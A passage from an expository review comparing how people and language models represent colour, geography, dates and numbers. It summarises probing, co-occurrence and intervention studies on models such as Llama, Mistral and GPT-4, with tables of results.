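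The early-blind students agreed with each other much less. Their map accounted for 44% of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79% for the sighted group. Five said they had used the spectrum or a colour wheel, but the ten who said they hadn't also produced a circle as a group. They reported learning about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on what to wear.

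A later study, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Colour-blind participants produced the normal colour circle when they ranked colour names, but the circle collapsed along the red–green dimension when they ranked colours shown to them. The colour structure a person learns from language can therefore differ from the one they see.

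In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan looked to text for the source of people's associations with colour words. They reanalysed ratings of nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe, from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. The two groups gave similar ratings, though the blind participants varied more. Projections of fastText vectors onto the same scales predicted both groups' ratings, but predicted those of the sighted group slightly better.

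They then retrained the embedding after removing parts of the text. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "red" and "hot", made no real difference to the predictions. Removing sentences with linking words, such as "ice", which connects blue and cold, took out 31% of the text and weakened the predictions substantially. A different cut that took out 80% of the text weakened them less, so the loss of text wasn't the only cause. Most of what the embedding learned about colour therefore came from indirect connections, such as "yellow" and "ripe" both appearing near "banana".

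Blind people may reason about colour as well as pick up such connections. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, while sighted people's correlated with each other's at 0.72. Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, for example that a fairy tale book would be colourful to hold children's attention. A text-only version of GPT-4 correlated with both groups at 0.50. For pairs of objects with the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, GPT-4's estimates of the difference in colourfulness correlated with blind people's at 0.60, but not significantly with sighted people's (0.23).

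## Linear maps of places and dates

People and text-only models learn about places and dates in more similar ways than they learn about colour. Sighted people can check what they read about colour against what they see, but nobody can observe the year 1776, and most people know most of the world's cities only from maps, news and conversation. Places and dates also have exact values, so researchers can compare a model's vectors with latitude, longitude or the calendar without collecting human judgements.

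### Reading coordinates from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" to three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and took the vector at each name's last token, in every layer. Their linear probe, a ridge regression, computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for latitude and another for longitude, or a single sum for a year. These are the *R*² values on held-out names, 60% of the way through each model:

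| Names | Number | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

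The linear probe's accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the probe with a small neural network made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name also had little effect, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a high score doesn't show that the model has anything like a map. Suppose the model's vectors record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could give the "Norway" direction a weight of 65 and the "Peru" direction a weight of −10, and it would place every Norwegian town near 65° north. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the researcher's coordinates.

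To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would score 0.5. For the 70B model, the error for a country's places rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe was fitted without them. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from guessing, while leaving out deaths from one century made almost no difference. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes positions and concede that groupings other than countries could produce the same result.

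A simpler method gives the probe less room to learn the map itself. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and ordered other texts along the resulting direction, much as semantic projection orders animals by size. This put US State of the Union addresses in roughly chronological order. But speeches from different decades also use different words, so the order may reflect vocabulary rather than anything like a timeline.

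### Geography in word counts

In 2009, the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that latent semantic analysis recovers the relative locations of cities. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so counts of which words appear in the same passage contain a rough map. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark object that such studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they didn't use their own, much larger lists to test static embeddings.

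Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did. The first static baseline averages the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. The second uses vectors that a program called Wikipedia2Vec learned for individual Wikipedia articles, so that each person or place has its own vector even if it shares a name with another. These are the results for names that have an article vector:

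| Source of vectors | Latitude, longitude (*R*²) | Median error | Year of death (*R*²) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors do about as well as Llama on dates. Barenholtz describes them as matching Pythia on places, too. Their *R*² does match Pythia's, but their typical error is twice as large. The article vectors also have an advantage, because a transformer must infer from the name alone which Springfield or Henry is meant.

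*R*² is a poor measure of whether a model has a detailed map. Barenholtz calculated that placing every town at the average position of its country would score about 0.96, higher than Llama's score. Giving every historical figure the average year of death for their century would score almost 1. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no set of vectors put people in a meaningful order. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

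The worldwide probe probably understates what Llama's vectors contain, however, because most of the variation in its data is between countries. After Barenholtz removed everything a place's country could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe, which covered only American places, reached an *R*² of 0.80 on the same model. Some of that accuracy may come from sorting places by state.

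Barenholtz also looked for words whose similarity to a place name correlates with the place's longitude. The names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were more similar to the names of American universities such as "purdue". A probe can estimate longitude from many such associations, even though none of them gives a position.

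### Why the months form a circle

Co-occurrence can also produce specific shapes. In many models' vectors, the months form a circle and the years a curved line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both from a single property of text. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P*ᵢ the overall frequency of word *i*. The pair's excess over chance is

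*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Methods like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this table. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for two words on a common scale, *M* depends only on how far apart they are on it. January and March should then have the same excess as June and August. This is nearly true for months in Wikipedia, where the excess falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

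To see what follows, number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and let *d* be the gap between two months by the shorter way round the calendar. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that *M* = 3 − *d* in arbitrary units. January's row of the table is then

3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2

and every other month's row is the same list, shifted along. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix.

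Now give each month *j* the number cos(30°*j*), which goes through one full wave in a year, and multiply the table by this list. In the row for month *i*, the months *d* steps before and after it have the same value of *M*, and their cosines add up neatly:

cos(30°(*i* + *d*)) + cos(30°(*i* − *d*)) = 2 cos(30°*d*) cos(30°*i*)

Every row therefore adds up to cos(30°*i*) times the same constant:

3 + 2(2 cos 30° + cos 60° − cos 120° − 2 cos 150°) − 3 cos 180° = 14.9

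If multiplying a list by a matrix only scales the list by a constant, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and the constant is its eigenvalue. The list of sines is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, and faster waves are eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of any table in which *M* depends only on the gap, whether or not its values are 3 − *d*. The values affect only the eigenvalues.

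Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With every eigenvector set to length 1, the two largest coordinates of month *i* are

1.58 × (cos 30°*i*, sin 30°*i*)

The months lie in order on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The circle accounts for 83% of the variation among the twelve vectors, and waves that repeat three and five times a year account for the rest. With the exponential decline found in real text, a wave that repeats twice a year also appears and bends the circle into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle.

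Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles. The slowest wave rises from the earliest year to the latest, and the next slowest falls and then rises again. Plotted against each other, these two waves trace an open horseshoe, and the faster, smaller waves add ripples to it. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

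A linear probe can recover the date from such a curve. The slowest wave puts the years in order, and adding faster waves in the right proportions spaces them evenly. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe that uses *r* coordinates falls at least as fast as about 1/*r* for years and 1/√*r* for places, which vary in two dimensions.

They also compared the theory with data for the 48 contiguous US states. If co-occurrence depended only on distance, the main patterns in the vectors would vary slowly across the country, for example from east to west. They found similar patterns in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Google's Gemma 2 2B, though for Gemma they first had to set aside the largest pattern, which tracked whether a state's name had two tokens. The proofs cover only word vectors, so the case for applying the theory to large models depends on such resemblances.

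### The circle without the month pairs

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues simulated this by editing the co-occurrence table. They set *P*ᵢⱼ to *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for every pair of months, which makes *M* zero, and computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values that had been erased. (They left out "May" when finding the circle, because the word has another meaning.)

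Their explanation is that a hidden variable, the time of year, affects many words besides the months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, word *i* has a seasonal peak *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *g* is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, the excess for any two seasonal words depends only on how far apart their peaks are, which is the property that produces the circle. Erasing 144 entries from a table of 625 million barely changes a pattern that so many words share.

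The vectors also have to be compressed for this to work. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the zeros left by the erasure. With 1,000 dimensions, each month's position has to fit its relations with the rest of the vocabulary, as in latent semantic analysis. Karkada and colleagues checked the explanation by building vectors from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without month pairs. The circle reappeared, but not when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

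### Does the model use its map?

A model might never use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can test this by changing the vectors and seeing whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama 2 whose activity tracked place or date. In the 7B model, they fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences such as one saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted.

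They also switched off single neurons and looked for the text that the model then predicted worst. For one "space neuron", the ten worst cases were all about climate, such as the classification of a tropical savanna. For another, all ten were about Europe. These neurons affect predictions, but they may be responding to "tropical" and "European" rather than to coordinates.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited vectors in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) along a whole coordinate probe, using a prompt that asks which country a place is in. Moving the vectors towards the place's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it almost to zero. The drop may not show that the model uses these coordinates, because 80 steps in the wrong direction could take a vector far outside its normal range and disrupt much more than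 geography.

In their most specific test, Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's vector for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the top answer did not change. The scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own predictions.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by the more obvious method of turning halfway round its circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the model's vector from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60%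 of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 stayed distinct, although both correspond to March.

This model does have a circle of months at the token that names the month. But at the position where the model computes its answer, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle may have a role in that step.

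Results from questions about layouts and routes are also mixed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes partly recovered spatial variables, with an *R*² of at most 0.40. Replacing the vectors in the middle layers changed the models' answers, but the paper concludes that the spatial information is fragmented and only weakly connected to the models' decisions.

### Agreement with the world and agreement with people

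All these comparisons test models against facts about the world. Models and people can both be right about where Rome is without organising geography the same way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared structure, because the facts alone don't explain them.

People's mental maps contain well-known mistakes. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is northwest. People seem to infer a city's position from its state's, and Nevada is mostly east of California. Similarly, most people wrongly thought that Toronto was north of Portland, because Canada is north of the United States. People also tend to line up continents, so they assume Rome is south of Philadelphia, when it is slightly north.

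Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on 14 questions about the direction from one city to another, asking each question ten times. In seven of the questions, the positions of the larger regions containing the cities suggested the wrong direction. The models answered those correctly 16%, 33% and 7% of the time, respectively, compared with 86% to 89% for the other seven.

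Greater difficulty may explain some of the errors on the misleading questions, but probably not all of them. Fulman and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as directions got closer to due north, south, east or west, and Toronto is only 4 degrees south of due east from Portland. However, Rome is about two degrees of latitude north of Philadelphia, and Lisbon is about two degrees south of New York. All three models got Rome wrong every time and Lisbon right every time, as one would expect if they treated southern Europe as south of the northern United States.

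This suggests that models and people share a distortion, but the evidence comes from very few questions and old models. The distortion may also have a different cause in models than in people, since models could learn the mistakes directly from texts written by people with distorted mental maps. GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but still got the direction between them wrong, so it had the facts but didn't use them.

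Barenholtz's results suggest a way to look for the same distortion inside a model. Llama's probe placed towns in the right country well but ordered them poorly within it, which resembles how people seem to reason about Reno. However, any imprecise method that relies on countries, including averaged word vectors, would produce this pattern. A better test would compare the probe's errors on particular pairs of cities with people's. Neither Barenholtz nor Gurnee and Tegmark made that comparison.

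### Years that shrink with distance

Dates allow a similar test, because the gap between two years can feel larger or smaller than it is. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared three explanations of the ratings: the difference between the years' logarithms, as in human judgements of number, the number of digits that differ, and logarithmic distance from a reference year *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, the last of these is

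distance = | log |*R* − *i*| − log |*R* − *j*| |

If two years are on opposite sides of *R*, the distance between them is the sum of the two logarithms. With *R* set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10 = 0.69, while the distance between 1615 and 1625 is 0.025. The more recent decade therefore spans about 28 times the distance of the earlier one.

This third measure fitted most models' ratings best, and more clearly in larger models. When the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithm fitted most models best, so the reference year isn't just an effect of the digits. Li and colleagues fixed *R* at 2025 because fitting it to each model generally gave uninterpretable results. A separate estimate based on where models distinguished neighbouring years most sharply gave 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

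Related patterns also appeared inside the open models. Especially in the larger ones, neurons that responded more to years than to plain numbers were least active for years near the present, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of a year's distance from the present. Probes mostly recovered the ordinary logarithm of the year in early layers and distance from the reference year in later ones.

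The pattern may come from the training text. Li and colleagues also examined three embedding models and found that years in the distant past and future were bunched together. Writers have described few distinct events for 2400, so little in the text distinguishes it from 2410. In Karkada and colleagues' terms, this breaks the symmetry that produces an even curve, because a ten-year gap no longer has the same effect everywhere.

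Li and colleagues describe the result as human-like, but they collected no ratings from people. Instead, they compared it with the Weber–Fechner law, a general finding that people notice a given difference less as the quantities get larger. Testing whether people compress history around the present to the same degree would require asking them to rate the same pairs of years. Including people of different ages would be especially informative, since someone born in 1950 may well find 1965 and 1975 further apart than someone born in 2000 does.

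## Numbers and the human mental number line

Models place remote years close together, but researchers had no human ratings to compare with this finding. Psychologists have collected human data on plain numbers since the 1960s, and the results follow a few simple laws that researchers can look for in models.

### How people compare numbers

In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they judged which of two digits was larger. They found a distance effect, in which people were faster when the digits were further apart, so 1 against 9 took less time than 1 against 2. In 1971, John Parkman reported the size effect, in which people slow down as the numbers get larger even if the gap stays the same, so 8 against 9 takes longer than 1 against 2. Both effects fit the rule that speed depends on the ratio of the larger number to the smaller. They are also hard to separate. *A Neural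 Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.84 between the difference and the ratio of smaller to larger for pairs from 1 to 9.

The usual explanation is a mental number line, on which nearby numbers are hard to tell apart. If the line is logarithmic, the distance between *a* and *b* is

|log *a* − log *b*| = |log(*a*/*b*)|

and only the ratio matters. In natural logarithms, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, and so are 50 and 100. But 8 and 9 are only 0.12 apart. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 100, the number in the middle is 10.

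Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can detect is a fixed share of the quantity, called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 10 from 12, and 100 from 120. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the human range for number as 0.10 to 0.25.

Weber's law fits a logarithmic number line, but it also fits an evenly spaced one on which people's errors grow in proportion to the number. If a person's sense of 10 is typically off by 1 and their sense of 100 by 10, they will confuse 100 with 120 as often as 10 with 12. Asking people to mark where numbers belong on a drawn line gives better evidence about spacing. As AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) describe in *Number Representations in LLMs*, young children and people with little schooling space the marks roughly logarithmically. Schooling makes the spacing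 more even, although some compression remains when people estimate or deal with large numbers. A model could therefore match the number line of young children but not that of educated adults.

Models have no reaction times of this kind, because a transformer does the same computation for a token whether the comparison is easy or hard. Researchers instead look at the distances between the model's vectors or at its mistakes.

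### A logarithmic line or a linear one?

AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for a number line in six open models. They put numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on into prompts such as "17=17, 95=95, 1004=1004, 12=", which lead the model to repeat the last number. They read the vector at the final equals sign and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these vectors varied most. They also used partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method, to look for a direction that follows the numbers' actual values.

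To measure the spacing, they fitted the step from group *i* to the next group as *αβ*ⁱ. If numbers are evenly spaced, each step is ten times the one before, so *β* is 10. If the spacing is logarithmic, all steps are equal and *β* is 1. A *β* below 1 means even stronger compression. As a control, they repeated the analysis with random strings of letters about as long as the numbers. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between true order and position along the main direction:

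| Model | Order, numbers | *β*, PCA | *β*, PLS | Order, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |

In five of the six models, the numbers were nearly in order along the main direction, and their spacing was roughly logarithmic or more compressed. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals this compression, but the PLS values are also far below 10 in every model except Mistral, where the estimate is very uncertain.

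The letter strings are a bigger problem, because Mistral and Pythia also put these in order, mostly shorter before longer, and with strong compression. The length of a written number grows roughly with the logarithm of its value, since each extra digit multiplies the value by about ten. A direction that encoded only the number of digits would therefore have a *β* of about 1. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because in all six models the main direction accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among letter strings.

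The results in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) are evidence for a logarithmic number line, although the title seems to suggest an evenly spaced one. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave three models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, then fitted a linear probe to the vectors at each layer to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values, although fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. By "linearly", they mean that a weighted sum of a vector's entries predicts log *n* at least as well as a small neural network does.

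Cacioli (March 2026) reconciles the two papers differently, proposing that the line is logarithmic but that a smooth logarithmic curve is straight enough locally for linear probes to succeed. This is true over short ranges. If a model's vectors contained log *n* and nothing else about a number, a linear probe for *n* itself would have an *R*² of 0.99 for the whole numbers from 100 to 200, 0.76 for those from 1 to 1,000, and only about 0.3 for numbers spread over two to ten digits, like those of Zhu and colleagues. Local straightness therefore couldn't explain a good linear fit over their range. Their result doesn't require that explanation, because they had already taken logarithms.

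### Digits on circles

Arithmetic requires exact values, so a number line is not enough. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' incorrect answers tend to have one wrong digit. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to output 633 or 823 than 834.

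They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the model's vector to a point on a circle, with digit *t* at

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

so that 9 is next to 0, and 3 is opposite 8. On numbers kept out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral-7B. In most other bases, the figure was below 20%, and putting the whole number on one large circle worked less than 1% of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its digit code can't simply come from reading the digits one by one.

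To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit's point halfway around its circle while the model answered questions like "375 + 0 =". Moving the point for the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Zhu and colleagues also found that one digit could be changed independently of the others. When they replaced the vector for the 5 in "5678 + 1234" with one from the first digit of 9999, the model answered 10,912, which is 9,678 + 1,234.

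Digit circles are closely related to sinusoidal codes, which represent a number by its position on several waves, much as a clock shows the time with several hands. A wave with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and one with a period of 2 separates odd from even. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from such waves and applied it to the input vectors for 0 to 999. In most models, it identified numbers left out of its training with nearly perfect accuracy, and it did much better than probes for the value or its logarithm. In Llama 3 1B, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four vectors to fit the waves lowered the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. But OLMo 2 32B had hardly any wave pattern and still got over 99% of additions and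 subtractions right, so the pattern isn't necessary for simple arithmetic.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared eight models from three families (Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2). Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), the models' vectors for numbers matched each other more closely than their vectors for 1,000 random tokens did. The 63 strongest wave frequencies in the number vectors were also identical across models. These results show agreement between models rather than with people, though people may share some of this structure, since odd and even are part of how they think about numbers.

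### Waves from frequency alone

The wave pattern can look more meaningful than it is. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in static embeddings, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They then tested whether a linear probe could tell which numbers share a last digit. Their score runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect classification. All the models learned from the same 10 billion tokens of web text, some of it altered:

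| Model and text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, unaltered text | 85% |
| Transformer, at most one number in each passage | 45% |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 29% |
| Transformer, each number replaced by a random one, keeping overall frequencies | About 0% |
| word2vec, unaltered text | 29% |
| LSTM (an older kind of network), unaltered text | About 0% |

The waves were present in every row. They show only that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors. If the vectors for 17, 27 and 37 are scattered widely around their average, a probe can't separate them from numbers that end in 8. How often each number appears is enough to produce the waves, but a probe can identify the last digit only if the model has also learned which words and other numbers each number appears with.

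### Numbers as strings of digits

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The numerical one is logarithmic and, apart from a tiny adjustment for zero, equals

1 − smaller/larger

so 1 and 2 are 0.5 apart, as are 50 and 100. The other is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200, but 3 for 199 and 200.

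On average, numerical distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with ordinary subtraction lowered the combined figure to 57%. The share explained by edit distance alone fell to 16% when the numbers were marked as integers in code, as in int(100), and rose to 31% when they were marked as text, as in str(100).

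Confusing numerical distance with string similarity can cause practical mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes was closer to a target concentration of 785 parts per million: one with 685, which shares more digits with the target, or one with 791, which is closer in value. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such problems, and in 47% of those with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did, so string similarity can affect a model's ratings without affecting its decisions. The study collected no ratings from people, who might also call 100 and 200 similar because both are round, so it doesn't show how much of the string effect is specific to models.

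### Separating geometry from behaviour

Cacioli tested whether a logarithmic arrangement of number vectors accompanies human-like comparisons of numbers. He measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each placed in five sentences, in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. He then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these distances with those on a logarithmic number line and an evenly spaced one. The logarithmic line fitted better at every layer in the upper half of the models. At Llama's best layers, it scored 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the evenly spaced line. Qwen-2.5-7B, added later, showed the same pattern with somewhat lower scores.

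For behaviour, Cacioli used comparisons that a model can't answer by matching digits, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". These are the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 |

Two of the Weber fractions are in the human range, but their confidence intervals extend well beyond it on both sides. Llama's accuracy also varied less with the ratio between the numbers than a person's would. It rose from 75% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be about 57% and almost 100% accurate at those ratios, assuming their uncertainty grows in proportion to the number. Llama's errors on the easy pairs probably come from something other than imprecise representations of number, such as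 misreading the expression.

Mistral had the logarithmic geometry without the ratio effect. Cacioli attributes this to a broken link between the vectors and the answers, citing Mistral's score of only 50% on plain numbers such as 47 and 83. However, both original models scored above 97% on plain numbers in another experiment in the paper, so the prompt may have caused the low score. The vectors for durations and distances were also arranged logarithmically, yet Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at judging which was longer. These questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes.

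The best evidence that Llama's behaviour does not follow from the geometry of its representations comes from an intervention. Moving Llama's vectors along a "magnitude" direction in an early layer changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as moving them in random directions. At the layer where the geometry was most logarithmic, the magnitude direction had hardly more effect than a random one. The effects are small, and the direction comes from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers. Still, the result gives no reason to think that Llama compares numbers using the logarithmic line found with RSA.

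Cacioli's measure could hardly have detected the digit and sinusoidal codes. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, all but 15 end in zero, so they have the same last digit and the same position on any wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10. Suppose a model represents *n* by three numbers:

(log *n*, cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10))

The distance between 20 and 70 is then log 3.5, or 1.25, the same as on a logarithmic line. But 25 is on the opposite side of the circle from 20, so they are 2.01 apart. This model therefore puts 20 closer to 70 than to 25, and a test that includes 20 and 70 but not 25 would not detect this. The planned check for waves was to run only if the smooth curves fitted poorly, and they didn't. The check for digit effects considered how many digits a number has, not which digits they are.

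The same example shows how the competing findings can all be right. A linear probe can recover log *n* from the first entry, and a circular probe can recover the last digit from the other two. The result of a distance measure depends on which numbers the researcher chose.

### How the task changes the geometry

A number also has different neighbours in different tasks: 7 is close to 8 in counting, but it belongs with 3 when telling odd from even. In *The Representational Geometry of Number* (February 2026), Hu, Niu and Varma put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and primality. They read the vectors three quarters of the way through four models, including BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematics.

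Apart from parity and primality, which were analysed separately, the tasks largely preserved the arrangement of the numbers. Numbers that were further apart or had a larger ratio had less similar vectors, consistent with the human distance and ratio effects. Difference and ratio are closely correlated for numbers from 1 to 9, so these two results are nearly the same result. The size effect is more informative, and it appeared in all of these tasks in BERT. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared for "bigger than" and "the number after" but not for "lower than" and "the number before".

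The tasks mostly used different directions in Qwen2.5-Math's representation space. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, although a linear map could align most pairs of tasks well. The odd-even direction was almost perpendicular to the magnitude direction (88.8 degrees), so the model can represent 7 as odd without changing its position on the number line. The direction for primes was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction, which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

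Hu and colleagues conclude that tasks share the relations between numbers, not their positions. But in sentences such as "The number after two is three", the context already contains a neighbouring number, which may create some of the order the study finds. A number line found with one prompt is also weak evidence about how the model represents the same numbers in other contexts.

### Which human effects do models reproduce?

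Language models reproduce the compression of the human number line better than the behaviour it is meant to explain. People show a distance effect even with single digits, but *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3's answers to single-digit comparisons were too certain for any effect to appear, although one did appear when it compared the sizes of animals. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. The model was therefore least accurate on the pairs that people should find easiest, those that differ in the hundreds.

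Models come closer to the human pattern when the numbers are in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and made more mistakes when the two numbers were close. Seven smaller models scored 50% to 70%, although a linear probe on their vectors identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases. Two of the seven almost always chose the second number. As in Cacioli's study, the models often failed to use information that was present in their vectors.

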